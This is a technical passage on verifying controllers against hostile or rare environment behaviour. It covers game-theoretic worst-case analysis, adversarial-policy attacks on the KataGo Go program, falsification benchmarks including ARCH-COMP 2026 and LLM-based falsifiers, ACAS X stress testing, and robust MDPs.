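After 29,956 trips through the corridor without a failure, an engineer can claim with 95% confidence that the average-case probability of success is at least 0.9999. The worst-case probability is still zero however many trips succeed, because an opponent can shut the door on the next trip and trap the robot.

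Trials can give only an upper bound on the robot's worst-case success probability. If an opponent beats the robot 90% of the time, that probability is at most 0.1. Trials against an opponent who always loses don't give a lower bound, because a different opponent might still win.

An opponent who chooses the environment's moves poses a separate problem from rarity. If a door shuts by chance on one crossing in a million, a long enough test will measure that rate. But a person who has shut the door once in a million crossings may shut it on every crossing from now on, or only when the robot carries something valuable. The past frequency describes only that person's past decisions, and more trials don't bring it closer to any true rate. Importance sampling doesn't help either, because its weights require the normal probability of each move, and an opponent's moves have no fixed probability.

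*When Actions Disappear* (2026) tested programs that had learned small games, such as simplified poker, by disabling some of their actions, much as a broken motor would disable some of a robot's. An adversary that chose which actions to disable did 2.2 times as much damage as random removal in a poker game with 50 states, and 4.8 times as much in one with 5,531. Further training did not help the programs recover.

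In game theory, the value of a game is the best worst-case success that any controller can achieve. The door game has a value of 1 because of the loop. A policy's exploitability is the value minus the policy's own worst-case success. The exploitability is 1 for the corridor and 0.5 for the coin toss.

### An opponent who withholds a move

In *PAC Learning in Turn-Based Stochastic Games with Reachability Objectives*, Asadi, Chatterjee and Kebis give a short argument that no method can guarantee that a controller will learn to beat a hostile opponent by playing against it, however often they play. In their example, the opponent moves first and has an extra action that makes the controller win immediately. An opponent playing well would never choose this action, but it can do so in every training game, so the controller wins each time and never sees the rest of the game.

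The earlier example of two buildings whose doors to the goal and the trap are swapped can show why this defeats any learning method. Suppose the doors now open at the first push, and a caretaker at the entrance sends the robot either straight to the goal or into the hall with the two doors. During training, the caretaker always sends the robot straight to the goal.

The samples from the two buildings are then identical, however long training lasts. As with the jammed doors, if ε is below ½, no policy can come within ε of the value in both buildings.

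Nothing in this example is rare. Every move has only one possible outcome, the game ends within two moves, and a single visit to the hall would show where a door leads. But the caretaker decides whether the robot ever enters the hall, so a known p_min or a deadline, which made PAC guarantees possible in MDPs, does not help.

The argument does not apply to a designer who has a map of the building or can start a run in the hall. In the door game, the designer would also have to operate the door, because the designer learns nothing new by placing the robot in the corridor if the caretaker keeps holding the door open.

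### Learning the game together

Asadi and colleagues therefore assume that the two sides cooperate during training and become opponents only afterwards. Each side runs a learning method it is given, and training ends when both have proposed a strategy. With probability at least 1 − δ, each strategy is then within ε of the value against any opponent, including one that took no part in the training.

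Earlier methods for these games, such as that of Ashok and colleagues, let both sides share everything they observed and run a single algorithm. In the newer approach, each side sees the current state only on its own turn, and the two sides' methods do not communicate. Both sides must know an upper bound on the expected conditional distance, which gives them a deadline.

The methods then work backwards from the deadline. For each state and time step, the side to move tries its actions repeatedly and selects one that is close to the best, given what both sides have already learned about later steps. The methods treat unexplored combinations of state and time step as extra targets, which steers play towards them. The number of samples is polynomial in the numbers of states and actions, the distance bound, 1/ε and 1/δ.

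In the door game, this means the caretaker must try both "open" and "shut" during training. A company that programs both sides in a simulator can arrange that, but it cannot expect the same of an outsider who wants the robot to fail. Self-play, in which a program trains against copies of itself, also puts both sides under the designer's control. It has produced programs that play the board game Go better than any human, but without a guarantee of this kind.

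### Attacking a Go program

The rules of Go define every legal move, so a Go program's model includes every move an opponent can make. But the game has about 10¹⁷² possible states, far too many for a solver to work through, so the strongest programs learn from a sample of games.

In 2020, Adam Gleave and colleagues showed a way to look for weaknesses in self-play policies. Using simulated humanoid robots that competed against each other, they kept one robot's policy fixed and trained an opposing policy, which they called an adversarial policy, solely to beat it. The fixed policies performed below human level, so their weakness might have been due to limited skill.

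Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tested this explanation on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo uses a neural network to suggest moves and estimate the chance of winning, and it searches through possible continuations. The amount of search per move, measured in "visits", largely determines how well it plays. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo plays like a weak professional without search and better than any human beyond about 128 visits.

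The attackers could give KataGo's network any position and read its output, but they had no access to its weights. Their adversary could win only by legal play. It began with random weights and learned by playing fixed versions of KataGo, starting with early, weak ones and moving on to stronger ones once it won often enough. When it searched for a move, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

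A game of Go ends when both players pass. The first adversary exploited this rule by luring KataGo into passing while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules. It won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. The researchers then changed KataGo so that it could not pass while the result was still open, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched version.

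They repeated the attack on the patched program and found a second, more serious weakness. Training this adversary took 1.01 million games, compared with the 56.6 million that KataGo had played in its own training, and about 14% of KataGo's computation. The adversary's results were:

| Version of KataGo | Visits per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patched | No search | 1,048 | 100% |
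| Patched | 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| Original | 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| Original | 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| Original | 10 million | 50 | 72% |

More search helped KataGo, but 10 million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The researchers also took five positions from games KataGo had lost and ran a billion-visit search on each. KataGo still chose a losing move in all five.

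In the attack, the adversary places a small group of stones that seems to be dead, and KataGo surrounds it with a ring of stones. Over the next hundred moves or so, the adversary surrounds the ring from outside and then captures it. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, and often reflects the danger only one move before the capture. A person who had played for a few months might have seen how to save the ring.

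The adversary is a poor player that reached roughly novice rank over more than 2,300 games on a public Go server. Amateurs beat it, yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals, so its success comes from exploiting one specific weakness in KataGo rather than from general skill. Without further training, it also won 6.1% of its games against the program Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. A strong human player on the research team learned its strategy from the game records and, without a computer's help, beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games.

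At 4,096 visits, KataGo would win almost every game against an ordinary human opponent. The 1,000 games against the adversary show that its worst-case win rate at that setting is at most about 3%.

### Why millions of games missed the weakness

In a 2023 discussion of *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, KataGo's creator, David Wu, estimated that large, vulnerable rings arise naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games. KataGo's training could still have included many of them, since a rate of one in 10,000 would have produced 5,660 examples. But training reduces a network's average error, and a mistake in so few games hardly affects the average.

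In self-play, the mistake was also unlikely to lose a game. Both players used the same network, so if it rated a ring as safe, neither player would have had a reason to attack it. The adversary consistently produced such rings because it had learned that they led to wins. Positions that had been too rare to influence KataGo's training then decided most of its games against the adversary.

Wu also suggested an explanation for how the network might misjudge rings, and was more than 70% confident that it was broadly right. A group of stones in Go survives only while it has liberties, which are empty points next to it. Each layer of KataGo's network passes information only between nearby points, so the network may count liberties by adding up partial totals along the chain of stones. This works if the chain branches but doesn't form a ring. In a ring, a partial total can travel round and include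 the same liberties again, which makes the group look safer than it is. Consistent with this explanation, the misjudgement disappeared in many positions when Wu edited the board to break the ring.

Idealized forms of self-play converge on a strategy that no opponent can exploit. KataGo's training only approximates them, and Wang and colleagues' results show that such training can leave a program highly exploitable even when it plays far above human level.

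### Attempts to remove the weakness

From December 2022, KataGo's developer started 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with rings, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary's win rate fell to almost nothing. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defense and two others. In one, they alternated between training an adversary and retraining KataGo against it for nine rounds. In the other, they built a new program around a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. They then trained new adversaries against each defended program:

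| Defense | New attack | Defender's visits | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training (December 2023) | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions in training (December 2023) | Two-stone "gift" | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions in training (May 2024) | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of retraining | Ring around a very small group | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of retraining | Elongated ring | 512 | 81% |
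| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones, and a rule against repeating earlier positions then stops it from recapturing. This attack involves no ring, so the extra training positions did not address it.

The defenses did make attacks harder. The elongated ring won only 4% of games when the defender used 4,096 visits. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the work by the research institute FAR AI, reports that the attack with a 65% win rate won only 27% of games at 65,536 visits. Still, the gift attack took only 6% of the computation spent on its victim, and the elongated ring took less than 5%.

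In the nine-round experiment, each retrained version quickly learned to beat the latest adversary in more than 95% of games at 256 visits. It also beat the earlier adversaries. But these success rates apply only to those opponents, and the next adversary usually found a slightly different ring that worked. Humans find the variants much alike and about equally easy to defend against.

The transformer's defeat suggests that counting liberties from neighbor to neighbor is not the whole explanation. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that only plays an opponent with its own strength and reasoning may never explore the positions that would expose its mistakes. They did not train a comparable program another way to test this.

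The newest network in these experiments dates from May 2024, so the results do not settle whether KataGo's later networks have the same weakness. A well-known match in 2026 doesn't settle it either, because it tested KataGo against one excellent player under particular conditions and was not a search for its worst case. *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… '인간지능' 희망을 봤다* (권, 2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one in July. Shin had a two-stone head start and KataGo had only 20 seconds per move, according to *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (羊城晚报, 2026). He won the second game by protecting his early lead.

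### Environments with goals of their own

Few people want to trap a delivery robot, and most doors have no operator. A designer who prepares for a hostile environment may therefore accept a slower robot, or reject a workable design, to guard against moves that nobody will make.

*Non-Zero Sum Games for Reactive Synthesis* (Brenguier, Clemente and colleagues, 2015) calls a fully hostile environment "most often a bold abstraction of reality". It is popular because it is simple and safe, since a strategy that wins against a hostile environment also wins against any other. But the resulting strategy can be overcautious, and a solver may find no winning strategy even when one exists against an environment that pursues its own goal.

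In the left turn across traffic, for example, the designers had to assume that the oncoming car would eventually move on. Brenguier and colleagues show how to derive such an assumption from the other driver's goal. One strategy dominates another if it does at least as well against everything the other side might do, and better in at least one case. For a driver who wants to get past the crossing, driving on dominates parking there forever. The solver discards both sides' dominated strategies and searches for a remaining controller strategy that wins against every remaining environment strategy.

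This requires the designer to know the environment's goal. If a caretaker wants to trap the robot, shutting the door is a good strategy, so the solver must still allow for it.

### Opponents with known strategies

*Playing Against a Partially-Known Opponent* (Asta and Avni, 2026) assumes that the environment follows one of several known strategies, but the controller doesn't know which. For example, a warehouse owner adds a second robot and knows that the first one always takes a direct route to its next package. The new robot must avoid collisions without knowing which package the first will collect.

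One of their examples can be pictured as a building with two doors and a caretaker who follows one of two routines. In the first routine, the caretaker shuts the left door when the robot approaches it, and in the second, the right door. A robot that heads straight for either door may find it shut. But the building also has a lobby, where the caretaker turns left in one routine and right in the other. The robot can go there first, see which way the caretaker turns, and use the door that will stay open.

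This strategy always works against the two routines, but not against an unrestricted opponent, who could follow the first routine in the lobby and then shut the right door. It also requires memory, because the robot returns to the same starting point and must choose differently there.

A solver must keep track of which strategies the opponent might still be following. With 100 states and 20 possible strategies, there are 100 × 2²⁰, or about 105 million, combinations of a state and a set of remaining strategies. Asta and Avni prove that any single controller strategy can reach only a small share of these, so checking a proposed strategy is quick. Finding a strategy is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast in every case.

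The designer may also know how often the opponent uses each strategy. Suppose there is no lobby, and the caretaker follows the first routine 90% of the time. The robot can't be certain of success, but it can choose the right door and succeed with probability 0.9. If the frequencies are unknown, tossing a coin to choose a door still guarantees a 0.5 probability of success.

These results depend on a complete list of strategies. The warehouse owner may be able to justify the list by reading the first robot's program. A list based only on past behavior can omit a strategy the opponent has not used yet. The nine rounds of Go training produced such a list, and the final program beat the earlier adversaries on it but remained vulnerable to a new adversary.

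### A worst-case limit with a good average

A designer can also combine the two measures of success. In what Brenguier and colleagues call beyond worst-case synthesis, the controller must guarantee a minimum level of performance whatever the environment does. Among the controllers that meet this requirement, the solver looks for one that performs well on average against the behavior the designer expects.

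The original door game leaves no room for such a compromise, because only the loop guarantees that the robot arrives. Suppose instead that the robot can back out when it finds the door shut, so that a failed attempt takes two steps and returns it to the start. The door shuts on 1% of attempts, and the robot must reach the goal within five steps in every case. Three possible policies are:

| Policy | Average number of steps | Worst case |
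|---|---|---|
| Always take the loop | 3 | 3 steps |
| Try the corridor once, then take the loop | 2.03 | 5 steps |
| Keep trying the corridor | 2.02 | Never arrives |

The second policy meets the five-step limit and is almost a third faster on average than the loop. Trying the corridor indefinitely would save only another hundredth of a step on average, but it would let a hostile caretaker keep the robot from ever arriving.

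If the designer has no reliable statistics, they can instead minimize regret, the difference between a policy's result and the best result possible for someone who knew the environment's strategy in advance. The loop is the better choice by this measure because it wastes at most one step, if the door would have been open, while trying the corridor once can waste two steps if the door is shut.

The five-step limit holds only if the robot can always back out of the corridor, but it does not depend on how often the door shuts. The second policy takes 2.3 steps on average if the door shuts on 10% of attempts, and five steps if somebody shuts it every time.

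## Searching for a run that violates the specification

Instead of waiting for a dangerous environment move to turn up in trials, an engineer can look for one. Falsification is an automated search for a run that violates a specification. It repeats four steps:

1. Choose the environment's moves for one run, such as when another car brakes and how hard.
2. Simulate the controller against those moves.
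3. Score how close the run came to a violation.
4. Use the scores so far to choose moves that may come closer.

The search ends when it finds a violation or uses up its budget of simulations.

The search chooses the moves itself, so it doesn't matter how rare they are. In a simulator of the door game, a search that tries both "open" and "shut" in the corridor finds the trap within two runs, even if the real door shuts on one crossing in a million. But the search can try only the moves that the simulator contains, so it won't find the weak floor panel if the programmers left it out.

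### Scoring a run

Signal temporal logic (STL) applies the operators "always" and "eventually" to quantities that vary continuously, such as speed, and gives each operator a time window. The formula □[0,20](speed ≤ 120), for example, requires the speed to stay at or below 120 for the first 20 seconds. STL also gives every run a robustness score ρ, which is positive if the run satisfies the formula and negative if it violates it. The size of the score is the margin. The rules are:

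- A comparison such as x > c scores x − c at each moment.
- "Not φ" scores −ρ(φ).
- "φ and ψ" takes the lower of the two scores, and "φ or ψ" takes the higher.
- □[a,b] φ takes the lowest score of φ in the window.
- ◇[a,b] φ takes the highest score of φ in the window.

For "always stay more than 2 m away", the score is therefore the smallest distance during the run minus 2. Runs with closest approaches of 5.1, 2.4 and 1.8 m score 3.1, 0.4 and −0.2. The third run violates the specification, and the second comes much closer to violating it than the first.

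*Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) gives an example that applies the speed limit above to a simulated car with an automatic transmission. The search sets the throttle at seven times and the brake at three. Full throttle at the first three times and none afterwards takes the car to 119.6 within 20 seconds, a score of about 0.4. Full throttle throughout takes it to 120.2, a score of about −0.2, which violates the limit.

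Scores can mislead a search when a formula combines quantities on different scales. The same car must also keep its speed below 35 for the first four seconds if the engine stays below 3,000 revolutions per minute. To violate this requirement, the car has to go fast while the engine turns slowly. Suppose the engine peaks at 3,400 and the speed at 30. The score is the larger of 3,400 − 3,000 = 400 and 35 − 30 = 5, which is 400. Raising the speed to 34 brings the car closer to a violation, but the score remains 400.

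### Why a graded score helps

Suppose a car drives a fixed route and must stay at least 2 m from a cyclist, who may set off across the route at any moment in a 100-second window. The closest approach is 1.9 m if the cyclist sets off at 63 seconds, and it grows by 1 m for every second earlier or later. The car then breaks the 2 m rule only if the cyclist sets off within 0.1 seconds of 63, which is 1/500 of the window.

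If each run returns only "pass" or "fail", every start that doesn't lead to a violation returns "pass", so the results don't show how close a start is to a violation. Picking starts at random then takes 500 runs on average. With scores, the search can try starts at one third and two thirds of the window. It can then discard the third of the window beyond the higher-scoring start, because the lowest score cannot be there. Sixteen such rounds shrink the window to 0.15 seconds. A run at its midpoint is then certain to violate the rule, so the search needs at most 33 runs.

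This method works because the score has a single valley. In *Part-X*, Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues (2021) note that the scores of real control systems are usually much more irregular, and that local searches often get stuck in a valley that isn't the lowest.

In the door game, the score can't guide the search, because it is the same for every crossing with the door open and changes only when the door shuts. This hardly matters with only two moves to try. But suppose the door shuts only when 20 switches are in one particular combination. All but one of the 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations score the same, so the search has to try about half of them on average. If the score instead counted the correctly set switches, the search could flip one switch at a time and would need at most 21 runs, but writing that score would require already knowing the combination.

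The car's gears cause a milder form of this problem. A gear is a whole number, so the scores for requirements about gear changes stay at fixed levels, such as 0.5, over wide ranges of throttle and brake.

### Choosing the next run

Stochastic optimization makes random changes and keeps those that help. Simulated annealing always keeps a change that lowers the score. It also keeps a change that raises the score by Δ with probability e^(−Δ/T), which lets it escape a shallow local minimum, and it gradually lowers the temperature T. For Δ = 0.5, this probability is 61% at T = 1 and 0.7% at T = 0.1. The method needs no knowledge of the system but often takes many runs.

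If each simulation takes hours, the search can use earlier runs to build a surrogate, a model that imitates the simulator and runs much faster. The search looks for a violating run in the surrogate, then repeats it in the original simulator. If the violation does not recur, the result helps correct the surrogate.

Bayesian optimization uses a surrogate that also estimates the uncertainty in its predictions. Suppose it predicts a score of 0.5 for one input, with a typical error of 0.1, and a score of 1 for another, with a typical error of 2. The second input is better to test because it has about a 31% chance of a negative score, while the first has almost none.

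Reachability-guided search uses a mathematical model to rule out many runs at once. A control program that can take any of five branches at each of ten steps has 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 possible sequences of branches. *RampoNN* (Tsujio, Al Faruque and Shoukry, 2025) groups such sequences and calculates a lower and an upper bound on the score of each group. If the bounds are 0.8 and 3.1, every run in the group has a positive score and so satisfies the specification, and the search can skip the group. If they are −0.5 and 1.2, the group may contain a violation and needs simulation. In tests on a water tank and a car engine, the method cut the time to find violations by up to 98%. The search can discard groups safely only if the designer supplies a limit on the model's error.

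Finally, reinforcement learning can train an adversary that watches the simulation and chooses one environment move at a time. During training, the adversary is rewarded for moves that bring the run closer to a violation.

### Results from the 2026 competition

ARCH-COMP is an annual competition for tools that test or verify systems in which software controls a physical process. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) describes its falsification category, which had eight tools. The benchmarks included the automatic transmission, a pacemaker, a line of five cars and an F-16 system that prevents crashes into the ground. Each tool had ten trials per requirement, usually with up to 1,500 simulations per trial.

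The table gives the number of successful trials out of ten for four requirements, with the average number of simulations in those trials in brackets. The input signals stayed constant between jumps at fixed times.

| Requirement | Random inputs | Simulated annealing (ATheNA) | Bayesian optimization (ConBO-LS) | Reinforcement learning (CRLFal) | Language model (GLLMPro) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
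| Speed below 120 for 20 seconds | 0 | 0 | 5 (1,132) | 10 (31) | 10 (1) |
| First gear, once engaged, stays engaged for 2.5 seconds | 10 (21) | 10 (86) | 10 (10) | 10 (41) | 10 (36) |
| Speed below 50 for 8 seconds if the engine turns slowly | 10 (472) | 9 (294) | 6 (782) | 10 (53) | 9 (317) |
| Gap between the last two cars at most 40 | 10 (16) | 10 (33) | 10 (18) | 10 (5) | 10 (2) |

Random inputs never violated the speed limit in ten trials of 1,500 simulations, while the reinforcement-learning tool needed about 31 simulations to violate it. For first gear, however, random inputs beat three of the four search tools, probably because the flat score gave those tools little guidance.

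The comparison is not entirely even, because ConBO-LS had to share one budget of 1,500 simulations among all of a system's requirements, and the ATheNA team studied how the systems work and added hints for each requirement. Khandait and colleagues declare no winner, because no tool was better than all the others throughout.

The permitted inputs can matter more than the search method. With signals that jump between constant levels, random testing found a violation of the first-gear requirement in all ten trials. In the part of the competition where entrants could choose the signals' shape, it found one in only one trial, after 923 simulations.

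### Language models as search tools

GLLMPro, which uses OpenAI's GPT-5, found an input that broke the speed limit on its first simulation in every trial. A purely numerical method has no information before its first run, but a language model can use the names "throttle", "brake" and "speed" to choose full throttle without braking as its first input.

Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues also tested this idea, with a tool that gives a language model the specification, the signal names and the results of the last ten simulations, including the moment that determined each score. The language model then proposes the next input. With GPT-5 mini, the tool ranked first or tied for first on 14 of 21 specifications when compared with the 2025 competition results. For six specifications, it found a violation on the first simulation in every run. It was limited to 100 simulations per run, while the other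 tools were allowed 1,500.

To see how much the names contributed, the researchers also gave a smaller model, GPT-5 nano, only numbered inputs and scores. It needed an average of 25.2 simulations to find a violation of the speed limit and failed in one of ten runs. With the names and the specification, it succeeded every time, in an average of 1.4 simulations.

The approach did badly where names helped little. GPT-5 mini never found a violation of two of the gear requirements. It found a violation of a requirement for a neural-network controller in only one of ten runs, whereas random inputs violated it in all ten, after 39 simulations on average. Each proposal for the transmission took about 82 seconds, so fewer simulations do not always mean a faster search.

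An engineer would test first for excessive speed caused by too much throttle. The results are weaker evidence about failures without an obvious cause, such as Alice's cycle of braking and ever sharper turns.

### ACAS X: simulation, search and proof

ACAS X is an aircraft collision-avoidance system that tells pilots how to manoeuvre when another aircraft comes too close. The US Federal Aviation Administration developed it to replace the older TCAS. Its testers look for near mid-air collisions, which *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) defines as two aircraft passing within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other. Researchers have examined ACAS X in three ways.

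The first is encounter simulation. As *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) explains, testers draw many encounters from a statistical model of air traffic and simulate the system in each one. If the traffic model is accurate, the fraction of encounters that end in a near mid-air collision estimates the failure rate. Failures that require an unusual combination of events may never appear in the sample.

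The second is adaptive stress testing, which Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, applied to prototypes of ACAS X. Finding any failure at all is often too easy. An oncoming car can always swerve into another car's lane at the last moment, and no controller could prevent the crash. Lee and colleagues therefore look for the most likely run that ends in failure. They train an adversary with these rewards:

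- at each step, the logarithm of the probability of the environment move it chose;
- at the end of a run with a failure, a fixed bonus;
- at the end of a run without one, −d, where d measures how far the run was from a failure.

Adding the logarithms of the moves' probabilities gives the logarithm of their product, so more likely runs earn a higher total reward. Suppose one failure requires a single move with probability 0.000001, and another requires three moves with probability 0.05 each. The logarithms add up to −13.8 for the first and −9.0 for the second. The adversary therefore earns a higher reward for the second, which is 125 times as likely.

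Lee and colleagues received ACAS X as a compiled program whose internal state they could not read or set, so their adversary chose the seeds of the simulator's random number generator. The same series of seeds always produces the same run, so the search could return to a promising situation by replaying the seeds that led there. It then tried new continuations with a tree search that balances promising branches against seldom-tried ones.

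The team tested encounters involving two or three aircraft and reported the near mid-air collisions they found to the ACAS X developers. They also ran ACAS X and TCAS side by side and searched for encounters in which only ACAS X failed. The same method can compare a software update with the previous version, which is useful because an update can invalidate earlier trials.

Finding the most likely failing run does not give the overall failure rate. If one failing run has probability 0.00001 and 1,000 others have probability 0.000005 each, the total is about 0.005, and the most likely failing run accounts for only 0.2% of it. Estimating the total requires ordinary sampling or importance sampling.

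The third way is formal proof, which can cover infinitely many encounters at once. As a simplified example, suppose two aircraft approach each other at the same height. One stays level, and the system tells the other's pilot to climb at 25 feet per second. The pilot reacts after 5 seconds and then accelerates upwards at 8 feet per second squared, reaching the full rate of climb 3.1 seconds later, after gaining 39 feet. The aircraft gains the remaining 61 of the required 100 feet in another 2.4 seconds. The advice therefore works whenever it comes at least 10.6 seconds before the horizontal distance falls to 500 feet, whatever the speed of approach.

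Jeannin and colleagues (2015), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, derived conditions under which ACAS X's advice is safe and proved them correct. They then checked the advice from the version under development against these conditions and found cases that violated them. Such a violation does not always lead to a collision, since the system may still correct its advice later in the encounter.

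Encounter simulation and stress testing examine only the runs they simulate, so neither could have shown that advice is safe in every encounter of a given kind. A proof can show this, but as Lee and colleagues point out, such proofs often depend on simplified models. The proof in the example above does not cover encounters in which the other aircraft starts climbing at the same time, which could keep the two at the same height. Stress testing can find such an encounter because it runs the actual software with simulated sensors, aircraft and pilots. Of the three methods, only encounter simulation estimates how often failures happen.

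### What an empty search means

If a search finds a run that violates the specification, anyone can replay the run and confirm that the controller can fail in that simulator, but a search that finds no violation proves very little without further assumptions.

The 2026 competition included a steam condenser whose pressure must stay within a narrow range. None of the tools that tried found a violation of this requirement, although one was already known. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues list the 2025 results of FReaK, a tool that did not take part in 2026. FReaK had found a violation in all ten trials, after 45 simulations on average, and the benchmark had not changed since.

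A search that finds no violation doesn't support even the statistical claims that random trials allow. If 1,500 inputs drawn independently at random all pass, an engineer can say with 95% confidence that at most about 0.2% of possible inputs cause a violation. This calculation does not apply to a search, which picks each input based on earlier results and concentrates on a few regions. Pedrielli and colleagues point out that this selective sampling also makes the search fast.

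A search that tries every possibility and finds no violation proves that the controller meets the specification. For a robot that always takes the corridor in the door game, two runs are enough, one with the door open and one with it shut. Continuous inputs cannot all be tested, so a guarantee has to rely on an assumption about the inputs between those tested.

### Guarantees for an empty search

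One such assumption is a limit L on how quickly the score can change with the input. A run with score s then shows that every input within a distance of s/L is safe. In the cyclist example, the score changes by at most 1 per second, so L = 1. Suppose an engineer tests 100 starts, at 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 seconds and so on up to 99.5, and every run satisfies the rule. The two lowest scores are 0.4, at 62.5 and 63.5 seconds, so each of those runs proves safe only the starts within 0.4 seconds of its own. Together the 100 runs cover everything except the interval from 62.9 to 63.1 seconds, which is exactly where the violations are.

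The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Testing 100 values of one input takes 100 runs, but testing every combination of 100 values for each of the ten throttle and brake settings takes 100¹⁰ = 10²⁰ runs. The engineer must also know L, but a gear change can make the score jump, and then no finite L exists.

Part-X, the method of Pedrielli and colleagues, gives a probabilistic guarantee instead. It divides the space of inputs into regions and fits a statistical model of the score to each one. If the model predicts with enough confidence that all scores in its region are positive, Part-X labels the region as satisfying the specification, and if it predicts with enough confidence that all are negative, Part-X labels the region as violating it. Otherwise, Part-X splits the region and tests more inputs. Finally, it estimates the share of the input space that violates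 the specification.

The guarantee for each region uses a bound on the share of inputs that have the wrong label:

error ≤ (ln(1/p) + ln(1/α) + 2 ln n + 1) / n.

Here n is the number of tests in the region, α is the permitted risk that the bound is wrong, and p is a probability taken from the fitted model. With p = 0.5 and α = 0.05, 20 tests give a bound of 53%, which is almost useless. Reducing it to 1% takes about 2,000 tests in that one region. In the competition, Part-X began with 20 tests per region and had 2,000 in total.

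The proof assumes that the score is smooth within regions and that the main parameters of the statistical models are known, but in practice Part-X has to estimate parameters from the tests. The bound also comes from a theorem about random samples, whereas Part-X chooses some tests because violations seem likely there.

The competition results suggest that these assumptions matter. On the F-16 benchmark, Part-X found no violation and put the 95% confidence upper limit on the violating share at zero. Four other methods found violations in all ten trials, after averages of 46 to 389 simulations. The organizers' checker did not yet support this benchmark, but the language-model tool of Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues also found a violation on its first simulation in every run.

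In another case, the five cars had to keep a minimum distance from each other. Part-X found violations in 19 of 20 trials, and the checker confirmed them, yet the upper limit on the share of violating inputs was again zero. Where the score is continuous, an input with a negative score always has other violating inputs around it, so the true share must be above zero, though it may be very small. A designer would be wrong to read the result as "no violations".

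Even a correct limit would describe a share of the possible inputs, not the probability of failure in use. A region covering a millionth of the space may contain the inputs drivers use most often, or the one an opponent would choose.

Coverage measures support a weaker claim, namely how much of something the tests have reached, such as the branches of a program or the cells of a grid laid over the inputs. A single run can achieve full branch coverage by executing all five branches of the control program described earlier, yet leave 9,765,624 sequences of branches untested. Dividing each of ten inputs into three ranges gives 3¹⁰ = 59,049 cells. One clean run in each cell shows nothing about the cell's other inputs unless the engineer assumes that inputs in the same cell behave alike. Coverage is still useful for identifying the branches or cells that no test has reached.

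### Violations that do not reproduce

A violation in a simulator may not happen in the real system. Suppose the simulator's distances can be wrong by up to 0.5 m. A run with a closest approach of 1.8 m violates the 2 m rule in simulation, but the real distance could be from 1.3 to 2.3 m. The simulated result is certain to match the real one only if the score is below −0.5 or above 0.5. The run that scored 0.4 could therefore be a real violation, even though the search counted it as a success.

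Searches tend to find runs that barely violate the specification, because they usually stop at the first negative score. At full throttle, the car exceeded the speed limit of 120 by only 0.2, and a slightly heavier car might have stayed within it. If the simulator's error is known, an engineer can continue the search until the size of the violation exceeds that error.

Some violations found by one program cannot be confirmed by another. FalCAuN, one of the competition tools, checks signals only at separate points in time and can miss what happens in between. Khandait and colleagues report that, for this reason, their checker could not confirm some of the violations FalCAuN found. In another case, the checker rejected valid inputs because the reporting format had rounded a throttle setting just below 61.2 to exactly 61.2, which the rules did not allow.

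Simplifying the simulator makes a search faster but adds another source of error. Sayom and Garcia (2025), in *Property-Guided Cyber-Physical Reduction and Surrogation for Safety Analysis in Robotic Vehicles*, studied a drone that should open its parachute whenever the battery runs low in flight. Because of a programming error, the parachute stayed closed if the drone was too low or too high. They reduced the model to two flight modes and two quantities, battery level and altitude, and the smaller model reproduced the failure with a fraction of the computation.

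Sayom and Garcia checked the reduction by running the same configurations in both models and comparing the verdicts. This check also tests only a sample of configurations. If the parachute also failed to open during a sharp turn, the smaller model would not show it, because it contains no turns. An engineer can check any violation found in the smaller model by replaying it in the full one, but this will not reveal violations that the smaller model cannot produce.

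## Training against a worst-case environment

Besides searching for failures in a finished controller, a designer can train the controller in a worst-case environment, which works against it. The controller then learns to cope with the moves that this environment can make, which may be fewer than the moves it will meet in use.

### Robust Markov decision processes

In an ordinary MDP, each action has one fixed probability distribution over the next states. In a robust MDP, the designer instead gives an uncertainty set, which contains the distributions that might be the true one. The best policy is the one with the highest reward under the least favorable distributions in the set. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) traces the idea to the 1970s, though it became an active field of research only in the mid-2000s.

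Let U(s, a) be the uncertainty set for action a in state s, r(s, a, s′) the reward for moving to state s′, and γ the discount factor. The robust Bellman equation defines the value v(s) of each state:

v(s) = max over actions a of { min over p in U(s, a) of Σ p(s′) × [r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′)] },

where the sum runs over all next states s′. The controller picks an action to make the value high, and an imagined opponent then picks a distribution to make it low. To solve the equation, a solver starts with any guess for v and repeatedly replaces it with the right-hand side. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so with γ = 0.95 the error falls below 1% of its original size within 90 rounds.

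If every uncertainty set contains only one distribution, the problem is an ordinary MDP. If every set contains all distributions over the possible next states, the opponent can send the controller to any of those states with certainty, just as the environment can in a reactive game. Most applications use sets between these two extremes.

### Rectangular uncertainty sets

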